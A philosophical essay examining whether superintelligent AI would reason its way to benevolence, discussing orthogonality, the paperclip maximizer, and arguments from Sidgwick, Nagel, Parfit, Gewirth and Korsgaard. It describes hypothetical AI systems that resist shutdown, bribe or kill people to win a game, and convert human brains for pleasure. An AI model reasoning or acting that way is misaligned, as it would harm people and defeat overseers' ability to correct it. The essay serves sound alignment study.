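# Would superintelligent reasoning converge on benevolence? The case for impartial concern and the evolutionary arguments against it

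## What would it take for a superintelligence to reason its way to benevolence?

Moral philosophers have long disagreed about whether reason alone can lead a person to care about strangers. The dispute now has practical importance because some researchers expect AI development to produce a *superintelligence*, a system that far exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain. If sound reasoning leads any mind to care about everyone, a superintelligence might reason its way to benevolence even if nobody had tried to make it benevolent. But if sound reasoning only works out what follows from the values a mind already has, a superintelligence with bad values would pursue them very effectively.

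The hopeful view has recent defenders. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral values are objective and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will align with those values whether or not its designers want it to. According to *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026), if there are moral facts to discover, superintelligences are much more likely than people to discover and act on them. Others seem to take the connection for granted. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken assumption that a more intelligent machine will also be more moral.

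That assumption has a little historical support. The philosopher Leonard Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported Nazi Germany. But many of the scientists who fled were Jewish, and had reason to oppose Hitler however intelligent they were. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, also names exceptions: the physicist Philipp Lenard and the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller, both Nazis, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare experiments on prisoners. And all these people had human feelings and a human upbringing, so their record is a poor guide to how a mind without either would behave.

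### A paperclip maker that studies ethics

Suppose a company builds a superintelligence and gives it one final goal, to make as many paperclips as possible. A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake. The machine will also seek iron ore, but only to make paperclips. The example goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Bostrom granted that, to the extent ethics is a matter of thinking, a superintelligence could easily do it better than people, but he held that its designers would choose its original motivations.

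Suppose the machine now studies ethics, perhaps to predict the people who could switch it off, and soon writes better ethics papers than any professor. Dung agrees that a superintelligence might do this. It reads about the principle of *universal benevolence*, that one individual's good matters no more than the equal good of any other, and every argument for it. Would it then stop making paperclips when making them kills people?

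Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines such a machine comparing its goal with a rival one, preserving ecosystems. Because it has not yet changed its goal, it judges both options by the number of paperclips they would produce, and keeping the old goal nearly always wins. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not judge by some more fundamental measure of value. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier to do. Häggström admits that this answer is a bit circular, since it assumes that a mind can have a fixed final goal, which the hopeful view disputes.

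Nearly all people who read the same books already care about their own good, and most show *partiality*, giving extra weight to themselves, their families or their groups. One can argue for benevolence by asking what justifies the limits of that concern. The paperclip maker has no concern for anyone's good that such an argument could widen. It protects itself only because a working machine makes more paperclips.

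*Moral realism* is the view that some moral truths hold independently of anyone's attitudes, including the attitudes people would have after reflection. If it is correct, killing people for paperclips is wrong whatever the machine values. Realism is a claim about what is true, whereas *convergence* is about whether reasoners who start from different values would end up in agreement if they reasoned well with full information. For readers who find realism obscure, *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay on how well the long-term future might go, suggests asking instead whether humans, aliens and AIs would all arrive at the same ethical views under the right conditions, or whether only minds that began close together would. Benevolence would require more than agreement, since they would also have to agree on the right thing and care about it. The essay expresses doubt that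 this would happen even if realism is true.

### Two senses of intelligence

Much of the disagreement about the paperclip maker comes from the word "intelligence". In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses it for something like instrumental rationality, meaning skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent can use this skill to pursue any goal. A broader notion of rationality also covers the assessment of goals. Bostrom illustrates the difference with Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way unless they fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday, yet he has no false beliefs and may plan superbly. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that and claims only that the man could still be intelligent.

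Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that warnings of AI catastrophe switch between the two notions. Their example is a vastly improved program for the board game Go. In the usual disaster story, the program works out that it could win by bribing its opponent, that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing everybody would improve its chances. To reach these conclusions, it has to reason about the world outside the game. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can do this would never notice that some things matter more than winning at Go. People sometimes revise their goals on reflection, and a system that outdoes people in virtually every domain should be able to do the same.

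Häggström replies that greater intelligence does not make an agent more likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because intelligence includes avoiding false beliefs. The Go program can consider the proposition that killing everybody is bad, but it should accept the proposition only if it is true. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the proposition is false. Müller and Cannon therefore need a sense of "bad" that does not vary with the agent's goals. Whether one exists is a question about moral truth, which a definition of intelligence cannot settle.

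The answer depends on which definition is used. In the instrumental sense it is close to a plain no, since a skill that can serve any goal does not determine which goal an agent has. An optimist can instead say that a fully *rational* agent must recognise everyone's good as a reason to act, but someone then has to show that a machine needs this richer rationality to outdo people at science, business or war. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) draws the same distinction between intelligence, the ability to optimise for a given goal, and wisdom, the ability to judge whether that goal is worth pursuing. It holds that a system may have either without the other.

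### The five claims

An argument that takes the paperclip maker all the way to benevolence needs these claims:

1. There are moral truths, or requirements of reason, that bind every rational agent.
2. They require impartial concern.
3. Reasoning can find them, even though the values from which it starts had other causes.
4. They move an agent that finds them strongly enough for it to act.
5. The AI systems that people actually build will be agents of this kind.

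Häggström calls a shorter list of claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order": an objectively true morality exists, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and knowing it compels the agent to act on it. The list doesn't specify what the true morality requires, and it covers every sufficiently intelligent agent, including any that people build.

Moral requirements could be binding even if realism is false. *Constructivists* hold that moral truths follow from an agent's standpoint. Some, following Immanuel Kant, mean the standpoint that every agent has simply because it acts. If they are right, morality binds the paperclip maker too. Others mean the standpoint of the agent's particular values, and the paperclip maker's values imply very little about how it should treat people.

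Binding requirements don't have to be impartial, either. *Rational egoists* believe that each agent has reason to promote only its own good, and according to common sense, parents have special duties to their own children. Forethought expects that if moral realism is true, the correct morality would probably strike most people as very weird, even alien.

*Evolutionary debunking arguments* challenge the claim that reasoning can find such truths. According to these arguments, natural selection gave people their values by a process that did not track moral truth. The claim about motivation draws on *moral internalism*, the view that sincerely judging an act to be required necessarily brings some motivation, or some reason, to do it. But the argument requires enough motivation or reason for a superintelligence to act benevolently, which internalism does not guarantee.

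Philosophers write about rational agents in general, so the claim about the particular AI systems that companies build is easy to overlook. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published guidance instructing Claude never to cross certain lines, such as helping to kill most of humanity, however compelling the argument for doing so. Under this guidance, a persuasive case for crossing one of these lines should make Claude more suspicious, and Claude may admit that it cannot answer an argument and still refuse to act on it. This is a sensible precaution against manipulation and bad reasoning, but it also means that at least one developer does not want argument alone to determine how its model acts.

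All five claims have to be true. Someone who gave each a probability of 80 percent, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all five together a probability of about 33 percent. Some of the claims may also be in tension with each other. Dung reports a 2020 survey of philosophers in which about 65 percent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41 percent accepted or leaned towards internalism. Dung thinks realists are clearly more likely than others to reject internalism, so the share who favour both is probably smaller than one would expect from the two figures alone.

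If any one of the claims is false, the argument fails, but that does not mean AI will be malevolent. The paperclip maker has no ill will toward anyone. A machine that could never reason its way to benevolence might still be benevolent because its designers made it so, or might treat people well because cooperation serves its goals. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider several such routes to good behaviour and find them insufficient, or unlikely without deliberate design, which is a reason to design AI carefully.

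Even a sound argument for benevolence would not guarantee human survival. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* in which the true morality tells agents to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence that obeyed it would have strong moral reasons to rebuild all available matter, including human brains, into whatever arrangement yields the most pleasure. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the superintelligence would use nearly all of the accessible universe to maximise pleasure but leave the Milky Way to humans. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) raises a similar worry about people, warning that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a cosmos full of blissful AIs.

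### Must, probably and could

Optimists make claims of different strengths. The strongest is that a superintelligence *must* become benevolent, so that no possible superintelligence would stay indifferent. A weaker claim is that it *probably* would, meaning that most of the superintelligences people are likely to build would become benevolent. The weakest is only that it *could*. This is easy to grant if there are discoverable moral truths that favour benevolence, since a designer might build a machine whose final goal is to find out what is right and do it.

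In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen explores how a machine might become benevolent without being given a benevolent goal. A goal like "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper. Nobody could program all the answers in advance, so the machine must work out its final goal by looking for the best fit among its possible goals and its beliefs. Because software can copy and rewrite itself, the machine will see no sharp line between its future self and another agent that carries on its projects. It will therefore treat its successors' goals as continuous with its own, then those of its predecessors, including its human designers, and then those of other people. Petersen argues that reconciling everyone's goals in this way plausibly just is reasoning ethically.

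The weak step in the argument is the move from taking on the designers' goals to taking on everyone's. A machine could learn exactly what its designers meant by "paperclip" without adopting the rest of what they care about. Petersen concedes that the argument would not apply to a goal simple enough to specify exactly, and puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical" at about 30 percent.

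The best-known denial of the strongest promise is the *orthogonality thesis*. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". He means instrumental intelligence, and he explains in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, not how easy it would be to give a machine a particular goal.

Taken literally, the thesis denies only that a superintelligence must be benevolent. It allows that one could be, and even that one probably would be, because the mere possibility of a superintelligent paperclip maker doesn't show how many real machines would resemble one. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) paraphrases the thesis modestly, as the claim that great intelligence "doesn't guarantee" any particular final goal. Dung observes that a superintelligence that was very likely but not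 necessarily moral would be consistent with the wording of the thesis, though perhaps not with its spirit.

The claim that every fully rational agent must be benevolent is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom allows that there may be moral facts which every fully rational agent would grasp and be moved by. The thesis could still be true, because a machine might reason superbly about means but lack some other faculty that full rationality requires. The case for a benevolent superintelligence then depends mostly on the claim about actual AI systems.

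Armstrong defends the thesis but thinks it is false if taken literally. An agent that wants above all to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe would cripple any agent that had it. Armstrong sets such cases aside and argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal. For agents that people could actually build, Armstrong makes the weaker claim that high intelligence constrains their possible goals extremely little, and adds that real designers will probably aim at a narrow part of that range.

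There are also possibilities between orthogonality and the Tall Order. Following a suggestion of Armstrong's, Häggström pictures an agent's final goal as a point that may move as the agent reflects. The point can settle almost anywhere if orthogonality holds, but only at the true morality if the Tall Order does. In between, there might be a few points where goals can settle, each attracting the goals that start near it. Reflection would then improve some machines and make others worse, and designers would need to start a machine's goal near a good settling point.

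*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values, arguing that evolved intelligence has values built in because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That may well be true of animals, but it supports the hope for a benevolent superintelligence less than it seems to, because survival favours partiality at least as readily as concern for strangers.

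## Can reflection alone show that everyone's good counts equally?

A person can work out that 7 + 5 = 12 without doing an experiment and without wanting it to be true. *Rational intuitionists* think that anyone who understands certain moral truths and reflects carefully can see that they are true in the same way. If the principle of universal benevolence is one of these truths, a reasoner could discover it whatever it valued beforehand.

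The fullest case for this view is in Henry Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics* (1907, first published in 1874). Sidgwick's argument still has followers, including Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, who defend most of it in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014).

### What "self-evident" means

A self-evident proposition is one that a person can see to be true just by understanding it, without inferring it from anything else. But a proposition may seem self-evident and still be false, as a straight line may look bent. Sidgwick therefore set four conditions that a moral principle must meet:

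- Its terms must be clear and precise.
- Careful reflection must confirm that it really seems self-evident, and is not just a strong feeling or a familiar opinion.
- It must not contradict anything else that seems self-evident.
- Other people who are equally good judges must not reject it.

He had good reason to be strict, because people see at a glance what etiquette requires and feel an impulse to comply, although etiquette rests only on custom. He also thought that if another mind rejects my judgment, and I have no more reason to suspect an error in that mind than in my own, I should be neutral for the time being.

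Most everyday moral rules fail these tests. Nearly everyone agrees that people ought to keep their promises, but only while the rule stays vague. It leaves open, for example, whether a promise is still binding if circumstances have changed radically and the person who received it has died. Once philosophers add enough exceptions to answer such questions, the rule no longer seems self-evident and people no longer agree on it.

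### The three axioms

Sidgwick thought that three very abstract principles did better. His axiom of *justice* is that if an act is right for me but wrong for you, our cases must differ in some way beyond our being different people. He admitted that this gives little guidance. It mainly puts the burden of proof on anyone who treats others in a way he would complain about if it were done to him. A consistent egoist can accept the axiom by holding that everyone ought to pursue their own good.

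The axiom of *prudence* concerns a single life. Sidgwick treats a person's good as a quantity spread over time, and says that when an experience happens is not in itself a reason to care more or less about it. I may prefer a pleasure today to a larger one next year because next year's is less certain, but not just because today's comes sooner.

Even this axiom has a possible counterexample, which Hurka (2014), in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A patient with temporary amnesia cannot remember whether she has had her operation. Her doctors say she either had a long, agonising one yesterday or will have a shorter, milder one today. She will hope she had the long one yesterday, although that would mean more pain in her life as a whole. If her hope is reasonable, then when a pain occurs does matter to some extent.

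The axiom of *benevolence* extends the same thinking from the moments of one life to the lives of different individuals. We form the idea of a person's good on the whole by adding up the goods of different moments. We can form the idea of universal good by adding up the goods of all sentient beings. The argument then goes as follows:

1. My good is not only good for me. It is part of universal good.
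2. From the point of view of the universe, my good is no more important than the equal good of anyone else.
3. As a rational being, I ought to aim at good generally and not merely at one part of it.
4. So I ought to regard anyone else's good as much as my own, unless it is smaller, less certain or harder for me to bring about.

Sidgwick compares this conclusion to the axiom that if equals are added to equals, the wholes are equal. He also uses the conclusion to repair an argument of John Stuart Mill's. Mill reasoned that because each person's happiness is good for that person, the happiness of all must be good for all of them taken together. Sidgwick objects that if each person desires only their own happiness, nobody desires the happiness of all, so the argument needs something like the axiom of benevolence.

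The comparison with parts of a whole doesn't settle whether everyone's good counts equally, because to apply it we must already know which parts deserve equal treatment. Hurka points out that a person's pleasures and pains also make up a whole, yet nobody thinks it irrational to want more of the pleasures and less of the pains.

The argument works against an egoist who claims that her happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, perhaps because nature designed her to seek it. She has no ground for calling it a more important part of the good than someone else's equal happiness. But if she says only that her happiness is the ultimate end *for her*, Sidgwick concedes that no argument can bring her to accept everyone's happiness as her ultimate end. The philosopher G. E. Moore, in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica*, thought this concession absurd and complained that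 Sidgwick never defines phrases like "for him all-important". But an egoist can explain that she means her own happiness gives her reasons to act and other people's does not, which makes sense even if it is false.

According to Hurka, Sidgwick's first edition derived benevolence from a claim about one's own good, while later editions treated the two as equally self-evident. The change matters for a mind like the paperclip maker, which has no concern for its own good to start from. It would have to see directly that a rational being should aim at good generally. If it considered that claim and did not find it evident, Sidgwick would have no further argument to give it.

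### An act that costs 10 and gives 15

Suppose that I can help a stranger at a cost to myself of 10 units of well-being. The stranger will certainly gain 15, and the act affects nobody else. These are the verdicts of Sidgwick's principles, along with those of rational egoism and of one form of partiality:

| Principle | Reasoning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | The answer must be the same if we swap places | None |
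| Prudence, as a rule about time | My loss matters equally whenever it comes | None |
| Rational egoism | I lose 10 | Refuse |
| Universal benevolence | 15 − 10 = +5 | Help |
| Partiality, with my own good counting double | 15 − 20 = −5 | Refuse |

Benevolence does not always require the sacrifice. If the stranger had only a 60 percent chance of benefiting, the expected gain would be 9 units and I should keep my 10. Sidgwick also thought that most people do the most good by looking after a fairly small number of others, generally those closest to them. Someone who counts everyone's good equally can therefore still spend more effort on their own children, as long as that is the best way to promote the good of all.

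Where self-interest and benevolence really conflict, as they do here, Sidgwick could not bring himself to say that benevolence wins. He thought the distinction between one individual and another "real and fundamental", and held that it is irrational to sacrifice one's own happiness to any other end. But he also found benevolence self-evident, so he seemed to have reason both to help the stranger and not to. He named this conflict the *dualism of practical reason*. Roberts notes in *A Fundamental Contradiction in Sidgwick's The Methods of Ethics* that Sidgwick called it the profoundest problem in ethics.

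The egoist side of the conflict goes beyond the axiom of prudence as Sidgwick stated it. That axiom forbids preferring the present to the future, but it doesn't specify whose good I should pursue. In a review of *The Point of View of the Universe*, Schultz calls the gap between the exact axioms and the dualism puzzling. Hurka argues that Sidgwick must have meant prudence to include a positive instruction to seek one's own good, since otherwise it wouldn't contradict benevolence. On that reading, though, prudence and benevolence fail Sidgwick's own test of consistency, and at least one of them must be wrong as stated.

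Sidgwick saw one way to resolve the conflict. If God rewarded people who made sacrifices for others, I would get back more than my 10 units. But Sidgwick had no intuition that the universe works this way, and he would not conclude that it does just because he wished it did. Schultz writes that Sidgwick devoted much of his life to psychical research, hoping for evidence that would support a more rational form of religion.

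Without such evidence, Sidgwick thought, reason would stop being a motive on either side when duty and self-interest clashed, and the stronger non-rational impulses would decide. Sympathy might win in a person, but the result in a machine would depend on whatever impulses its training had left it with.

### Nagel's man in the next bed

Thomas Nagel tried to break the tie in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) by showing that the egoist is wrong about her own reasons. In the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's summary of the central idea, I can look at myself from an impersonal point of view, as one person among others who are equally real. If I still think from there that my needs give reasons for action, it seems that they must do so because they are a person's needs, so other people's needs would give reasons too.

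In his Oxford lectures *The Limits of Objectivity*, Nagel (1979) applied the idea to pain. He imagines a man groaning in the next bed, and someone who asks how that pain could give anybody else a reason to want the man to have a painkiller. Nagel calls the question crazy, because pain is awful and the man's pain is as awful as yours.

This answer rests on the claim that severe pain is bad because of how it feels, not because the person in pain notices that it is hers. So when she later considers the pain from outside, Nagel (1986) argues in *The View from Nowhere*, the thought that naturally carries over is "This experience ought not to go on, whoever is having it." In philosophers' terms, the pain gives an *agent-neutral* reason, which applies to everybody, rather than just an *agent-relative* reason, which applies only to particular people, such as the person in pain.

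Carlson (1990), in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, replies that everyone's pain could be equally awful without being bad for everyone. The egoist agrees that the man's pain feels to him just as hers feels to her. She asks why his awful experience should be a reason for *her*, and repeating that it is awful does not answer her. Rachels (2002), in *Nagelian arguments against egoism*, examines several arguments of this type and finds that nearly all fail, though he gives some weight to an appeal to introspection. That seems about right. If pain seems bad before the sufferer has any thought about whose it is, the egoist needs to explain why only her own pain is a reason for her. But she might have an explanation, and a mind that had never felt anything like pain would have no such experience to introspect on.

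Nagel's conclusion is also weaker than Sidgwick's. He thinks agent-relative reasons are real as well, so the stranger's 15 units give me a reason to help but do not automatically override my own reasons for refusing. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, his view does not always require me to sacrifice my goals to other people's, which raises the question of how to balance the two. He is equally cautious in the later *Mind and Cosmos*, where he says that if my act will make another creature suffer, that "counts against doing it".

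### Parfit and the egoist without a self

Sidgwick noticed a weakness in egoism that he did not pursue. People ask utilitarians why they should give up happiness for a stranger, but they could also ask egoists why they should give up a pleasure now for a greater one later. David Hume argued that the self is only a series of connected experiences. If so, why should one part of the series care more about a later part than about a different series?

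Parfit took up this question in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his best-known case, surgeons transplant the two halves of a woman's brain into two bodies, and both patients wake up with her memories and character. She can't be both of them, because they are two people, and nothing favours one over the other, so she no longer exists. Yet she would be wrong to fear the operation as she fears death, since her relation to each patient contains everything she valued in ordinary survival. Parfit concluded that what matters is the continuity of memories, intentions and character, rather than identity. This continuity can hold to a greater or lesser degree.

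Rational egoism then looks odd, because it requires me to give full weight to every moment of my own future, including moments to which I am barely connected, and none to anyone else's. Parfit wrote that he had seemed imprisoned in a glass tunnel, and that its walls disappeared when he stopped believing in a deep further fact about his existence (quoted in Crisp 2025, *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*).

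But being less connected to my own future does not connect me more closely to strangers. Parfit discussed a young smoker who might rationally care less about the old man he will become. The boy could accept everything Parfit says about identity, keep smoking, and do nothing for anyone else.

Crisp adds that an egoist can accept Hume's view. If I am a series of experiences, I can still aim to make that series as good as possible, giving equal weight to all its parts, so Parfit's argument does not refute egoism. Crisp once defended something like Sidgwick's dualism, but he now finds egoism less stable than utilitarianism, for two reasons.

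Crisp asks us to imagine two planets. The beings on one are prepared to sacrifice value for no reason. Those on the other are entirely unselfish, and will give up their own good for others without caring whose good it is. Crisp finds the wasteful beings easier to accuse of irrationality than the unselfish ones, and infers that identity is a less secure basis for rational judgment than value is. This seems plausible, but it shows at most that unselfishness is reasonable. Benevolence as Sidgwick understood it also requires that selfishness be *un*reasonable, and the example can't show that because neither planet has selfish inhabitants.

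Crisp's other reason draws on a more radical view, which he associates with Buddhism, that perhaps there are only moments of consciousness and no self that lasts from one to the next. The egoist then has trouble saying whose good she is promoting, but it still makes sense to say that a world with more well-being would be better. However, Crisp acknowledges that this view also threatens the idea of an agent with reasons for action. If there is no such agent, utilitarians can still judge which world is better, but they can't conclude "I ought to aim at it."

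Rachels and Alter (2005), in *Nothing matters in survival*, try to show without any theory of the self that nothing about my continued existence justifies special concern for myself. They reject several arguments against this view, then favour it because it is simpler. But an egoist who finds her special concern for herself as evident as anything in ethics is unlikely to give it up for a simpler theory.

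### Singer's change of mind

These arguments have persuaded the prominent philosopher Peter Singer. In *On Becoming a Moral Realist with Peter Singer*, an interview with Perry (2018), Singer says he started out in the 1960s as an emotivist, someone who thinks that moral judgments express attitudes rather than state facts. At Oxford he adopted his teacher R. M. Hare's view that moral judgments are a kind of command that the speaker must be willing to apply no matter who occupies which position. On this view, a slave owner who says that slavery is right must accept that it would be right if he were the slave.

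Singer liked the result, since in practice it means taking everyone's interests into account. But Hare derived the requirement from the meaning of moral words, and the slave owner could stop using those words. If he talked about his own interests instead, Hare could not show that he was being irrational. Singer wanted impartiality to be a requirement of reason. For a long time he saw no good alternative to Hare's view, partly because he could not understand what an objective truth outside the natural world would be.

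Conversations with Nagel and early drafts of Parfit's *On What Matters* gradually changed Singer's mind, as did thinking about mathematics. He had suspected that mathematical truths are only true by definition. When he came to doubt that, the idea of truths known by reason alone seemed less strange, and he went back to Sidgwick's axioms and found them hard to deny. He claims only that the view is plausible and worth defending.

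Singer's story is evidence that a careful thinker can come to believe in moral truths against his earlier convictions. It is weak evidence that reflection produces impartial concern, because Singer already wanted everyone's interests to count before he became a realist. Becoming a realist changed his explanation of why they count. He and de Lazari-Radek rely on evolution to break the tie between egoism and impartial concern, since they think it discredits the egoist's intuition but not the impartial one.

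### Where a partialist can refuse

If every step holds and Nagel or Parfit has broken the tie, then any rational agent ought to help in the 10-for-15 case, however little it cares about strangers. We still wouldn't know what anyone's good consists of, though Sidgwick argues separately that it is happiness. We also wouldn't know whether to maximise total good or average good per person, and these goals can conflict when an act changes how many people exist.

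Someone who favours her own family can agree that a stranger's child matters just as much as hers from the point of view of the universe, and still deny that she must always act from that point of view. She then rejects the claim that a rational being ought to aim at good generally. The philosopher Robert Shaver argues that Sidgwick's axiom says only that everyone's good matters equally from the point of view of the universe. Hurka thinks Shaver misreads Sidgwick, because an axiom understood in this way would not tell anyone what to do. But Shaver's version is a much more credible account of what most people would accept than the one Sidgwick needed.

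The partialist can also accept that claim in a weaker form. Hurka's main criticism is that Sidgwick slides between two readings of his axioms. The weak reading is that I ought to promote everyone's good equally *other things being equal*. Hardly anyone objects to that, and even Immanuel Kant could agree, though he did not think benevolence permits lying or killing. The strong reading is that I ought to do so *all things considered*. This yields utilitarianism and rules out partiality, but it also implies that I may kill an innocent person whenever the benefits to others are slightly greater than the harm, and most people reject it. The weak reading, which is the only one with a claim to be self-evident, therefore leaves room for partiality.

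Sidgwick believed that ordinary people agreed with him. He wrote that a "plain man", if asked whether it would be right to seek his own happiness at the cost of someone else's greater happiness, would unhesitatingly say no. Hurka remarks that Sidgwick had not done a survey. Sidgwick also denied that it is self-evident that we owe more to our own children than to others, but Crisp suspects that the vast majority of rational people would disagree. In *Moral Truths and Moral Secrets*, Singer told Walker that even Parfit allowed that it might not be irrational to spare oneself a significant harm when a stranger would gain only slightly more.

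Even the weak reading makes the stranger's 15 units a reason for me to help, which is enough to refute rational egoism. If my own good counts double, my 10 units outweigh the stranger's 15, but they would not outweigh anything above 20. The weak reading doesn't settle whether my own good may count double, ten times or a million times as much as a stranger's. A paperclip maker that accepted this reading would have a reason not to kill people, but it could not work out from the axiom how much that reason weighs against making paperclips.

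## Does being a rational agent commit one to respecting others?

Sidgwick had no further argument for someone who considered his axioms and did not find them evident. A second family of arguments starts from the fact that even the paperclip maker acts for a purpose. Perhaps anyone who acts for a purpose must respect others who do the same or else contradict themselves. If so, the paperclip maker would be making a mistake by its own standards whenever it killed people, and it could find the mistake by thinking about what it was doing.

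These arguments rely only on what all agents have in common, not on moral facts that exist apart from agents. Sharon Street's constructivism instead starts from each agent's particular values.

### Hare and the word "ought"

R. M. Hare looked to moral language for a commitment to respect others. Under his theory, *universal prescriptivism*, which Singer once held, anyone who says "ought" must accept the same prescription with the positions reversed. Few slave owners could accept that they ought to be enslaved if they were in the slave's position.

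In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare worried about fanatics, who would accept their principles even when applied to themselves. His example was a Nazi who sincerely wants to die if he himself turns out to be Jewish. The paperclip maker is a purer case, since it would agree to go into the furnace whenever that meant more paperclips. Hare later argued, in *Moral Thinking* (1981), that nobody can fully know what a victim's position is like without coming to want, as strongly as the victim does, not to suffer in that position. Human imagination may work like that, but a machine might represent exactly how much people want to live without acquiring any such desire.

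Even people who could not accept the reversed prescription can avoid Hare's argument, as Singer noticed, if they stop using moral words. Hare could not reply that they were missing an objective truth since, as Singer told Perry, Hare thought the idea of objective prescriptions was nonsense. The paperclip maker could easily do without the word "ought", but it has to act to make paperclips.

### Gewirth's argument from action to rights

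The American philosopher Alan Gewirth therefore started from action, in *Reason and Morality* (1978). His argument is in the first person, because each step is something that an agent supposedly has to accept from its own point of view. Adapted from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, it goes like this:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I regard this purpose as good, in the sense that I think it worth achieving.
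3. Whatever my purposes are, I generally need freedom and well-being to achieve them.
4. So I must have freedom and well-being.
5. So other agents ought not to interfere with my freedom and well-being, which means that I have a right to them. (*Critics reject this step.*)
6. My reason for claiming this right is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
7. So I must accept that every agent has the same right.

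"Good" here means worth carrying out in the agent's view, not morally good, so a burglar also considers his burglary good. "Freedom" means controlling one's actions by one's own unforced choice. "Well-being" covers life, health, food, protection from theft and broken promises, education and income. Gewirth's conclusion, the *Principle of Generic Consistency*, requires agents to respect the freedom and well-being of everyone their actions affect, as well as their own.

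The paperclip maker can follow the argument up to step 5, because it does need electricity, working hardware and protection from people who would rewrite its goal. Step 5 requires it to move from what it needs to what people ought to do. A goalkeeper needs the striker to miss, but she doesn't think he ought to miss or that he violates her rights by scoring. Similarly, the paperclip maker can try to stop people from switching it off without believing they have any duty to leave it on.

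Gewirth would answer that an agent who denies having the right must think it acceptable for others to take away her freedom and well-being, although she has just agreed that she must have them. But "acceptable" can mean either consistent with what someone wants or permitted. An opponent's goal is unacceptable to a goalkeeper in the first sense, because she wants to win, but the rules permit it. An agent can also make no judgment about what others may do, in which case she neither permits nor forbids it.

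In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, a reply to critics, Gewirth explains that the right the agent claims at step 5 is only *prudential*, and that it becomes moral when the agent grants it to others. The difficulty remains. If my claim rests only on my own interests, then to be consistent I must admit that you have equally good grounds for making a claim on your own behalf, but neither of us has to uphold the other's claim.

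The later steps of Gewirth's argument are easier to defend. A superintelligence might accept step 5 but say that it has rights because of its superior intelligence, and that humans therefore have none. It would then have to concede that it would have no rights if it were less intelligent. But a less intelligent version of it would still be an agent that needed freedom and well-being, so by step 5 it would still have to claim a right to them.

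Gewirth's argument has had committed defenders. Beyleveld (1991) classified the criticisms of it and blamed the resistance to it on misunderstandings. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, translated the argument into formal logic and checked it with Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs. After some minor repairs, the conclusion followed from the premises. This answers the suspicion that the logic contains a slip, but someone who rejects step 5 will also reject whichever premise or definition takes its place in the formal version.

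In *Safety without alignment*, Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) propose basing AI safety on Gewirth's principle rather than on human values. They argue that people disagree about values and that an improving AI may shed the ones its makers gave it, whereas its rationality can only increase. If Gewirth were right, AI might become safer as it became more capable, but if step 5 fails, more capable systems would be more likely to notice. The proposal also leaves an engineering problem, which they acknowledge. A machine might contain both a theorem prover and a separate system that pursues its goals, and its designers would have to decide which controls the other.

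### Korsgaard's argument from valuing to humanity

Korsgaard starts from what a person does in valuing anything at all. The argument comes from *The Sources of Normativity*, a lecture series given in 1992 for The Tanner Lectures on Human Values:

1. I can step back from any desire and ask whether it really gives me a reason to act. While I am reflecting, I can't act until I have an answer.
2. I find the answer in some conception of who I am, such as a parent, a scientist or a citizen. Korsgaard calls this a *practical identity*.
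3. I need a practical identity because I am a reflective being, who cannot act without reasons. Korsgaard follows Kant in calling this reflective nature "humanity".
4. So if I value anything, I must value my own humanity, because it is the source of all my reasons.
5. Reasons are not private, so your humanity can be a source of reasons for me too. (*Critics reject this step.*)
6. So I must value your humanity as well as mine.

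Korsgaard admits that the early steps of her argument show only that I must act on some principle. That principle could be to satisfy my desire of the moment, to serve my interests over a lifetime, or to follow a system of laws that all rational beings could agree on. Requiring consistency doesn't settle which, because it only commits me to accepting that your humanity matters to you as mine does to me. Korsgaard accepts this objection, which philosophers have also raised against Gewirth and Nagel.

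Step 5 therefore needs its own argument, and Korsgaard adapts one from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose I invent a name, "S", for a sensation that nobody else could possibly identify. Whatever I feel like calling "S" will then count as S. I can never use the word wrongly, so it has no meaning. Korsgaard thinks reasons, like meanings, are rules that somebody can break, so it must be possible to share them.

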